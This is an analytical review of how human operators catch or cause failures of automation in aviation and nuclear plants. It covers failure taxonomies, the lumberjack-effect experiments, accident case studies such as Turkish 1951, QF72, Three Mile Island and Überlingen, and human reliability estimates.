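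The definition of failure changes how often operators seem to be needed. Suppose over a million flights an automatic throttle malfunctions twice, and on eight other flights it works as designed but acts on a false sensor reading. An analyst using the narrow definition would count two failures, but crews would have to step in ten times.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam. A faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false reading, and the automatic throttle went into its flare mode, which cuts the thrust for touchdown. Meanwhile, the autopilot held the aircraft on its descent path until it stalled (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024, *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*). Cutting the thrust would have been correct if the aircraft had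 been just above the runway.

Ozkazanc, a flight safety officer at Turkish Airlines, noted in a presentation that the aircraft had a history of radio altimeter problems, but also listed "No failures with automation during flight". That is right if sensors don't count as part of the automation. Van Paassen and colleagues accept that engineers can make this distinction, but argue that operators regard any loss of the automation's support as a failure. The operators' view is more useful for judging how well they work as a safeguard, because the crew had to notice and correct the loss of thrust whatever its cause.

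The crew had plenty of experience. The captain was an instructor with nearly 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737, according to Dekker (2023), in a human factors report for the Dutch Safety Board. The first officer was flying under supervision, with a safety pilot in the third seat. Dekker found that the airline's training at least matched the industry standard, but that the standard did not teach crews how the automation really works or how subtle failures affect it. Crews at other airlines were therefore probably vulnerable to the same surprise.

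### Sorting failures by mechanism

Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden project and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto wanted a definition that would cover accidents like this one, yet be specific enough for researchers to agree on what they were studying. They proposed a taxonomy of failure *mechanisms*, meaning characteristic ways in which equipment, software and people work badly or work badly together. It has three classes of problems that automation causes, and a fourth for human and organisational slips. In a reply to 15 commentaries on the taxonomy, Skraaning and Jamieson classified several accidents and incidents that Mumaw had compiled:

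| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automatic system loses a function or gives bad output | Midwest Express flight 490, where icing on instruments removed reliable airspeed readings |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation runs, but works badly with its sensors, the plant or other automation | Air Transat flight 236, where an active automatic system hid a component failure |
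| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design prevents operators from following or directing the automation | Asiana flight 214, where the autothrottle entered a mode the crew did not expect |
| Human or organisational slip | People set up, switch off or misunderstand the automation | The 1972 Eastern Airlines crash near Miami, where the crew accidentally disengaged the autopilot |

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 counts as a systemic failure because the automation worked as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for. It also counts as an interaction breakdown because the automation entered an unexpected mode.

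The boundaries between categories are unclear in other places too. The original version, in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024), lists faulty sensors as a systemic mechanism, yet the iced instruments on the Midwest Express flight count as an elementary one. The psychologist Shayne Loft asked how a hidden flaw in the automation's logic, which is systemic, differs from a hidden mode, which is an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually intend the hidden mode but not the flaw. This distinction helps designers, but a pilot faced with unexplained behaviour can't tell whether the designers intended it.

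In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) suggests overlapping labels instead of separate columns. An operator who doesn't know the automation well may have had poor training, a confusing interface or both, and labelling each cause would bring together the people responsible for training and for the interface. Chiou also worries that a heading such as "human performance challenges" will lead investigators to blame operators when an organisation had neglected its testing. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded some entries in response.

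Van Paassen and colleagues propose four classes of their own: basic, design-induced, coordination and systemic failures. Design-induced failures include those where designers did not foresee how their equipment would behave in use. On one airliner, for example, the cockpit door opened automatically when cabin pressure failed, slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that they should have included this kind of oversight from the start.

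Others would widen the term further. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, treats failure as something that happens to a whole system of people and machines, so human slips count too. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, list seven ways people and automation can fail together, only one of which begins with the automation failing. The others include an operator interfering with automation that is working properly, or ignoring good information from it. Skraaning and Jamieson resist widening the term this far because it could come to cover every bad outcome, and researchers could not build an experiment around it.

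The taxonomy would be more useful if operators responded differently to each class of failure. Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, objected that nobody had shown this, and Skraaning and Jamieson concede the point. Cooke describes an experiment that suggests the type of failure can matter. Three-member crews flew a simulated drone to photograph targets, and one member of each crew was an experimenter playing an AI. When part of a display failed, the other two worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the "AI" misunderstood a request, they kept repeating it or gave up on the target. Some assumed they were at fault because the AI ought to know the task better than they did.

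Most experiments use a narrow range of failures. Skraaning and Jamieson cite Kanaan and Donmez's review of research on automated driving, which placed 93 failure events in the taxonomy. Unexpected or hidden modes accounted for 82 of the studies, and only two used a systemic failure. Conclusions about how people handle "automation failure" therefore mostly concern failures unlike the systemic one on Turkish Airlines 1951.

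### The lumberjack effect

Many researchers believe that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. One explanation is that more automation leaves operators further out of the loop.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises it. The meta-analysis combined 18 studies that compared degrees of automation. Each study measured performance while the automation worked, as well as performance after an unexpected failure, situation awareness before it, or both. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but they lost situation awareness and coped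 less well with failures.

Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Loft points out that most experiments, including Loft's own, present a fixed number of failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. Operators in aviation and defence learn the circumstances in which it fails, so they can predict when they will need to intervene. If reactor crews do the same, laboratory studies will overestimate the problem. But that knowledge would not help with a failure the crew had never encountered, like the one near Amsterdam.

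### The Idaho experiments

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested the trade-off in two experiments on a simulated chemical plant. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, report both. Participants had to heat water, mix it with a fictional chemical in two tanks and supply two customers, while keeping seven temperatures, levels and concentrations within range. They worked with four degrees of automation:

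- **Manual:** the participant operated all the pumps, valves and heaters.
- **Intermediate:** the automation warned of a developing problem, proposed a solution and carried it out if the participant agreed.
- **Adaptable:** the participant chose which of four groups of tasks to hand over.
- **Automatic:** the automation ran everything, but the participant could take back any pump or valve.

The researchers hoped the adaptable design would provide the benefits of full automation without the drawbacks. The first experiment, with 101 psychology students, found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate designs. Each student had only about an hour, and many lost control of the plant and never regained it.

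The second experiment used 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had experience of process control. Each spent about ten hours on the task and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before the scored sessions began. All of them used all four designs. Every 20-minute run included two changes in customer demand and two faults, such as a pump that gradually lost flow without any explicit warning. The researchers recorded how long at least one of the seven values was out of range, and how often the plant shut down:

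| Design | Seconds out of range in the minute before a demand change | In the minute after production resumed | In the minute after a fault | Shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

The times follow the lumberjack pattern. Each step towards full automation improved times in normal running and worsened them after a fault. The adaptable design, which let participants choose what to delegate, did not remove this trade-off. Its times were close to those of full automation in normal running, but much worse than those of the intermediate design after a fault. Participants nonetheless rated it the least complex of the four designs and said it left them the most spare mental capacity, so an operator's preference may be a poor guide to which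 design is safest.

Even with this trade-off, full automation can be better overall. Compared with manual control, it saved 5.7 seconds out of range in a normal minute and cost 10.9 seconds in the minute after a fault. If a fraction *q* of all minutes follow a fault, full automation reduces the total time out of range when:

5.7 × (1 − *q*) > 10.9 × *q*

This holds as long as *q* is below about 0.34, or roughly one minute in three, and real faults are far rarer than that. But total time out of range is the wrong measure if a slow response to one fault can destroy the plant, because no amount of slightly better control the rest of the time would make up for that.

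The shutdown figures are less reliable than the times because one participant had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults. The overall rate was about 0.1 per fault across some 500 faults, so this participant accounted for nearly half of all shutdowns. Le Blanc and colleagues also report averages without significance tests.

The experiment does not show that lost awareness caused the slower responses. The researchers sometimes froze the simulation to ask participants which values were out of range and what had happened in the previous three minutes. Participants scored close to the maximum with every design. On recent events, they averaged 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under full automation. Scores on current values were lowest under manual control, possibly because more was going wrong. Another possible cause of the slower responses is that participants using automation had to switch the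 faulty pump to manual before they could adjust it.

### Licensed crews at Halden

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect by reanalysing a 2002 experiment designed for another purpose. Eight licensed reactor crews worked in a *full-scope simulator*, a working replica of a control room that models the whole plant. They used a computerised procedure system with four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual work.

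In each scenario Skraaning and Jamieson describe, the crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the system that relieves excess pressure, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve to stop the flow. Then a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or a failed pump, brought the relief system into use and made the stuck valve matter again. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the crew had to deal with the valve a third time. Each crew went through four versions with different valves and disturbances.

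More automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how well they handled the stuck valve. Their measured situation awareness increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

### What the critics and the authors say

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the support system stops working or gives bad advice. Here a valve failed while the procedure system was working, and a more automated procedure system might well have helped crews deal with the failure. Skraaning and Jamieson, however, say the automation could not continue, because with the valve stuck the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step of the procedure.

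The definition of automation failure therefore affects what the experiment can show. The automation failed only in the broad sense, in that a fault in the plant stopped it from doing its job. This failure was also fairly easy to handle, because a procedure that stops gives the crew a reason to look for a problem. If the aid had carried on and recommended a wrong step, the crew might have followed it, as most of Skitka's students did when their aid gave wrong instructions.

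Wickens and colleagues also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that an earlier procedure experiment did measure it. More automated procedures made routine work significantly more efficient but had no significant effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. However, the reported statistics imply only six participants, who were mostly engineers working alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

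The measure of situation awareness is the weakest part of the Halden experiment. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. Endsley adds that operators might have worked out what was important only in hindsight. Skraaning and Jamieson respond that the stuck valve was a recurring problem, so the crews had to keep it in mind throughout. They also say the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking measure that had correlated with a more conventional awareness test in two studies. Those correlations support the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire. An operator deciding whether to intervene needs to know the plant's current state as well as which readings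 matter.

With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on performance. Skraaning and Jamieson responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series, which they calculated gave them a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is their best reply, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect, and the added data do not change the kind of failure the crews faced.

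The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. As the degree of automation increased, they reported more difficulty cooperating with it and staying in the loop, and both results were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson say the crews may have disliked unfamiliar automation. Both readings are plausible. Operators' impressions of automation can mislead, as the Idaho participants' preference for the adaptable design suggests, but experienced operators might also notice a loss of control before it affects their performance in a test.

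Endsley also objected that the crews had no competing work, and competing work tends to bring out problems with automation. Skraaning and Jamieson say this is wrong because the crews were dealing with several plant problems at once. Endsley's other objection was that the crews might have learned from meeting similar faults four times. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order, although they concede that a more systematic method would have been good practice. Randomising the order prevents practice from favouring one degree of automation, but it does not make the later faults surprising. Skraaning and Jamieson also observed that many crews did not settle on the block valve as the solution, even when they had met the problem before.

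### What would settle the dispute

The laboratory studies show that the trade-off can occur, and the Idaho results show it in a task somewhat like running a plant, but neither shows that it affects trained crews. These findings and those of the Halden experiment could both be right. The Halden experiment shows that more automation doesn't necessarily make professionals worse at handling a fault in the plant, but it doesn't show that they would cope with an aid that misled them.

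Other Halden studies add some doubt about the lumberjack effect. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50 percent power, and crews helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for crews that had lost track of what the plant was doing and found 17 probable cases. After experts reviewed these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study included only high automation, so it cannot show whether crews would have done better with less.

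In another reanalysis, they tried to calculate the degree of automation in six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment. They counted how many automatic devices were active and for how long, and how often operators took over from them manually. Depending on the formula they used, they could get almost any ranking of the scenarios. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether such scales give designers useful guidance. This problem matters less when experimenters vary one aid and keep the task the same, as they did in Idaho, but it would limit how well anyone could predict a whole plant's safety from its degree of automation.

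Halden has since begun to study systemic failures directly. Skraaning describes a small laboratory in which individual operators run one simulated small modular reactor. In one kind of scenario, automation keeps working towards its normal target after a component fails, which hides the fault from the operator. In another, two automatic systems work against each other. The researchers aim first to find out whether such failures harm performance, and then to test ways of helping. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2025), a conference programme, lists a talk on the second of these experiments but gives no results. Even clear results would not settle the lumberjack dispute unless the researchers also varied the degree of automation.

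A decisive experiment would use licensed crews in a full-scope simulator and assign each crew to a low or high degree of automation. Researchers would measure routine performance over a long period in which the automation worked well. The automation would then fail once, without warning. For some crews it would recommend a wrong step, and for others it would act on a false sensor reading, as happened on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. Researchers would measure what crews knew about current plant values before the failure, and how quickly and correctly they responded.

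If crews with more automation did worse after both kinds of failure, the lumberjack effect would extend to professional work. If they did worse only when the aid itself malfunctioned, the narrow definition of automation failure would matter in practice. If a large enough experiment showed that they did no worse in either case, designers could stop treating the effect as a general rule.

The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. A crew can be surprised by its first failure only once, so each crew provides one useful result. For example, 20 percent of crews with low automation might fail to respond correctly, compared with 50 percent of those with high automation. Researchers would then need about 39 crews in each group for each kind of failure to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. Testing two kinds of failure would require about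 156 crews, compared with the eight in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment.

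## Correct and mistaken overrides on record

The airline industry records operators' failures as a safeguard far more thoroughly than their successes. This limits the use of ordinary flights as evidence of how often operators succeed. Ordinary flights should be the best evidence, because the world's airlines make more than 20 million jet flights a year, while simulator studies can test a few dozen crews at most.

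### Why caught faults disappear

When a pilot notices that the autopilot is following the wrong route and corrects it, the aircraft lands normally and nobody investigates. If the pilot misses the error and the aircraft hits a mountain, investigators spend months on the crash and probably list poor monitoring as a cause. Accident files therefore contain most of the cases where pilots missed an error and disaster followed, but few of the cases where they corrected one.

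Pilots and controllers seldom report their successes, because they regard adapting to routine problems as part of the job. The NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this gap in aviation safety data to a problem from the Second World War. Allied analysts mapped the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back.

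The share of accidents involving human error does not show how many accidents would happen without human operators, though people use it to argue for removing them. Reviews implicate human error in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents, and Uber cited pilot error when it called for fully autonomous air taxis "as quickly as possible". Suppose that over some period pilots prevent 100 crashes and contribute to four of the five that still occur. Human error is then involved in 80 percent of crashes, but removing the pilots would raise the number of crashes from five to 101.

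Some of the best interventions count as accidents. PARC/CAST (2013), the report of a joint FAA and industry working group, lists cases in which crews faced failures that no checklist fully covered. In 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust in both engines just before landing at Heathrow, and the crew kept it level and under control until it hit the ground. In 2009 birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, and the captain chose to land on the Hudson River. The NTSB concluded that this choice gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

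Cases like these are the best argument for having an operator, because engineers can automate responses only to situations they have foreseen, while a trained crew can sometimes improvise in others. The automation also helped in the Hudson landing, because the Airbus A320 limits how far a pilot can raise the nose towards a stall.

### One flight in five

PARC/CAST also produced the most quoted figure on how often crews deal with faults. It found that aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 percent of normal flights. The working group combined results from audits of 9,155 flights worldwide, in which trained observers sat in the cockpit and recorded threats, errors and how the crew handled them.

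The 20 percent figure covers malfunctions of any part of the aircraft, so a broken cabin-pressure valve counts as much as a faulty autopilot. It therefore does not measure how often automation fails, even in the broad sense, or how many of the malfunctions were dangerous.

*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) uses what its slides call "a thought experiment" to compare flights on which pilots managed a malfunction with accidents to which human error contributed. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 percent of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20 percent of the flights that ended safely, they did so on about 48.8 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for each accident involving human error.

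The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. PARC/CAST had called the malfunctions a threat, and Holbrook and colleagues described them as "requiring flight crew intervention". An article by the US pilots' union ALPA, *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), says that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for every accident that human error contributed to. The British pilots' union BALPA attributes the ratio to an estimate by "a NASA study".

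To count as a rescue, an intervention has to prevent an accident that would otherwise have happened, and nobody has measured how many of the 48.8 million did. The ratio is very sensitive to this:

| Share of malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the crew | Accidents prevented | Ratio to the 310 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 48.8 million | 157,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 to 1 |
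| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 to 1 |

BALPA notes that the calculation leaves out everything pilots do about problems other than malfunctions, so it could also be too low. PARC/CAST's observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60 percent of flights, and only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first programmed it. That work is valuable, but most of it is ordinary flying, and it is little evidence of whether pilots catch automation that has gone wrong.

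Crews have a less favorable record with serious malfunctions. PARC/CAST reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents that did not become accidents. Malfunctions occurred in more than half of the incidents and 15 percent of the accidents. This means that crews contained the malfunction in roughly eleven cases, and about four cases ended in an accident. The working group warns that its selection does not reflect how often such events happen. It chose cases relevant to flight path management and could not include serious faults that crews handled so early that nobody investigated them.

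The same report's findings on mode errors show that pilots also create some of the problems they later solve. A pilot who selects the wrong mode and then corrects it has managed a threat that would not have existed in an aircraft without a pilot.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false values in short spikes, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). These units supply the flight computers with readings such as airspeed and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the aircraft stalls. The ATSB found that the other two units kept working correctly.

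The autopilot disconnected almost at once. About two minutes later, the flight control computers accepted a false angle-of-attack value and pitched the aircraft down. These computers sit between the pilots' controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, and they work whether or not the autopilot is on.

To guard against bad data, the computers ignored a reading that jumped away from the others and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when that period ended, they could treat it as genuine. *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, on the blog flyingpenguin, quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Investigators also identified two other cases of similar faults in air data units, neither of which upset the aircraft.

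According to FlightGlobal, the command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A second, weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

The crew returned the aircraft to level flight and judged that it might pitch down again. They declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth, where they landed about 50 minutes after the first upset. The accident summary *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72* calls their response "timely and appropriate".

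The pilots could not have prevented the first pitch-down. Airline pilots who met an unexpected stall in a simulator took 4.1 seconds on average to respond, more than twice as long as the whole pitch-down command lasted. Switching off the autopilot would not have helped, because it was already off. If the pilots had known what was coming, they could have used the two minutes beforehand to tell everyone to fasten their seat belts, but no fault of this kind was known to have pitched an A330 down before.

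It is harder to say how much harm the crew prevented. They got injured people to medical help quickly and were ready for further upsets. But the false command ended by itself, and to establish whether the aircraft would have recovered without them, we would have to simulate the flight with no pilot input. Airbus removed the underlying fault by redesigning the algorithm.

### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the investigation record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes NTSB files. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

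BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says that the aircraft pitched down for about four to five seconds before the autopilot, which stayed on throughout, corrected it. The notice adds that the pitch-down probably happened as control switched between the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

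The automation both caused this upset and ended it. The crew contributed the decision to divert, which was sensible because they could not know whether the fault would return. If they had disconnected the autopilot, a natural reaction to an uncommanded dive, they would have switched off the system that was correcting it. An audit would still count this flight as one on which the crew managed a malfunction, so such a count is only a loose measure of how often crews rescue aircraft.

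Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a recent software release for the ELAC was vulnerable to *single event upsets*, in which one particle changes a value stored in a computer chip. In *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, more cautiously calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

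European and US regulators issued emergency orders on the day of Airbus's announcement, 29 days after the incident. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The approved replacement for version L104 was an earlier version, L103+. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need it, at three hours' labour each.

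Regulators acted so fast because the next event might have been worse. In EASA's worst case, an elevator movement exceeds what the aircraft's structure can bear. If a tail or wing fails in the first second or two, no pilot can take over in time. Only engineers could protect against that, and they had the chance because a mild case occurred first and people reported it.

### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the automatic safety systems responded correctly, but the operators overrode one of them. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at about four in the morning. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

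About two minutes later, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which replace lost water. Within another three minutes, the operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to a fraction of its normal rate.

The operators had reasons for the override. A light on the panel had gone out, which they took to mean that the relief valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. Their training had stressed never letting the pressuriser fill completely, since they would then lose control of the pressure. The low pressure suggested that the reactor was losing water, while the rising level suggested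 that it had too much, and they relied on the level.

The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived ordered a backup valve closed. The intervention was correct, but the core had already begun to overheat, and about half of it eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

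A similar relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same event at full power could damage the fuel, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

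### Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend. This depends on both crews complying.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and part of the ground-based conflict warning system was out of service for maintenance. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system signaled its crew to climb, while the 757's signaled its crew to descend.

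The 757 descended. One of the Tupolev pilots pointed out the system's instruction to climb, but the crew had already started down, and the controller, who could not see the automatic instructions, repeated the order to descend. Both aircraft kept descending and collided 36 seconds after the first instruction to climb, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew overrode their collision avoidance system to follow a controller's instruction. Someone worried about automation bias might have praised that decision. The German investigators found that the rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. International guidance has since made clear that pilots must follow the collision avoidance system even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

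This error, too, had happened before without disaster. In January 2001 the pilots of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 followed a controller's mistaken order to descend instead of an automatic instruction to climb. They then saw the danger and took evasive action, narrowly missing another Japan Airlines jet.

### Judging operators on both errors

Davis-Besse and the Japanese near miss show that accident files can omit mistaken overrides as well as successful ones. Most mistaken overrides probably do no lasting harm, because the operator corrects them or conditions leave room for error. Counting only the known rescues would therefore overstate how reliable operators are, while counting only the known accidents understates it.

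What matters for safety is the difference between the accidents operators prevent and the ones they cause:

net accidents prevented = *D* × *c* − *M*

*D* is the number of automation failures that would have ended in an accident without the operator, *c* is the share of these that operators correct, and *M* is the number of accidents operators cause by overriding automation that was right. If *D* is 40 over some period, *c* is 90 percent and *M* is 3, operators prevent 36 accidents and cause three, for a net reduction of 33. The accident records would contain only the four failures they missed and the three accidents they caused, and all seven would look like human error. If *M* were 40, operators would cause more accidents than they prevented, even though they still corrected 90 percent of the dangerous failures.

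As the two-by-two table of reliance showed, making operators more suspicious of automation tends to increase both correct and mistaken overrides. Locking the controls likewise blocks both kinds. A lock that would have kept the Three Mile Island crew from cutting back the pumps would also keep a crew from cutting back pumps that had started by mistake and were overfilling the system.

No one has published values of *D*, *c* and *M* for airline crews or reactor operators. Estimating them would require a record of every time automation went wrong, including the times the crew corrected it, and of every override of automation that was working properly. Analysts would then have to work out what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. French investigators worked this out for the opening seconds of the emergency on Air France flight 447.

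Flight recorders could supply part of that record. Holbrook and colleagues studied 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet on approach, and used an algorithm to find conditions that tend to come before the excess speed. They then looked for the same conditions in the other flights and found examples in which the pilot had acted early by selecting a lower speed or slowing the descent. Researchers could use this method to count successes that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the team published only examples, not a rate. Recorders also cannot show why a pilot acted, so the researchers recommend combining recorder data with interviews and cockpit observation.

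Collision warnings may be the best place to start studying overrides. Each warning gives a single instruction at a known time, and the flight recorder shows whether the pilot followed it. Analysts can then calculate how close the aircraft would have come if the pilot had done the opposite. Reactors could provide similar data, because plant computers log when emergency cooling starts and when operators reduce it. But these starts are rare, so the industry would have to pool records from many plants over many years, including cases that ended harmlessly, as Davis-Besse did.

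## How much risk reduction safety analyses credit to the operator

Nobody has measured what share of dangerous automation failures operators correct, but engineers need an estimate to argue that a new plant is safe enough to run. They get one from *human reliability analysis*, a family of methods for predicting how often people will fail at the tasks a safety case depends on. Its basic quantity is the *human error probability*, the estimated chance that an operator fails at a defined task, such as closing a particular valve within 20 minutes of an alarm.

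Suppose a reactor's feedwater controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and its automatic backup fails on one demand in 1,000. Without an operator, harm is expected once in 10,000 years. If the analyst estimates that the crew will fail to start a pump by hand one time in 100, harm is expected once in a million years, so the analyst has credited the crew with reducing the risk by a factor of 100.

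### Where the probabilities come from

Swain and Guttmann drafted the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). The analyst splits a job into successive tasks, draws them as a branching tree, gives each task an error probability and combines the probabilities.

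Analysts usually start from a nominal probability of operator error and adjust it for conditions such as stress, training and display quality. The SPAR-H method, for example, uses a nominal value of 0.001 for errors in carrying out an action. If an analyst decides that stress doubles the risk of error and a poor display multiplies it by ten, the estimate rises to 0.02.

Those multipliers depend heavily on judgement. Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye (2022), in *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability*, explain that analysts learn about a task by walking through it with experienced operators and reading plant records. But an error probability is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and plants rarely record how often operators did a task correctly. Pilots' successes are hard to count for the same reason.

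### Credit for time

The estimate falls steeply as the crew gets more time. The final version of the THERP handbook, published in 1983, includes a *time-reliability curve* for a control room crew diagnosing a single abnormal event that alarms have announced:

| Minutes since the event | Estimated chance that the crew has not diagnosed it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
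| 60 | 0.0001 |

Analysts subtract the time the crew needs to act from the time available. If the core will be damaged after 30 minutes and the crew needs 10 minutes to line up valves, the analyst has to use the 20-minute value, which is ten times worse than the 30-minute one.

The curve comes largely from expert judgement, and the handbook gives its values between 10 and 30 minutes an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. The curve also assumes that more time keeps helping. The crew at Davis-Besse took about 20 minutes to find their stuck-open relief valve, while at Three Mile Island the valve stayed open for more than two hours, until someone new arrived. Two events are too few to disprove the curve's probabilities, but they suggest that extra time does little for a crew that has settled on the wrong explanation.

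Some regulators give operators no credit for the first minutes of an accident. Germany's *30-minute rule* requires designers to show that automatic systems can control an accident for the first half-hour without any protective action by the crew. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case cannot rely on it. The rule protects against a crew that is slow, startled or out of practice, but not against one that does the wrong thing, as the Three Mile Island operators did when they cut back the emergency cooling within five minutes.

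For chemical plants and refineries, the international standard IEC 61511 instead caps the credit for any layer of protection that runs on the ordinary control system at a factor of ten. The cap covers an operator answering an alarm from that system, so the analyst has to assume that the operator fails at least one time in ten. To claim more, a company must engineer the alarm as part of a separate safety system. On the THERP curve, a crew with 30 minutes would have a failure probability of 0.001, so the two approaches can differ by a factor of 100 for what looks like the same job.

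### When the machine's failure makes the operator's more likely

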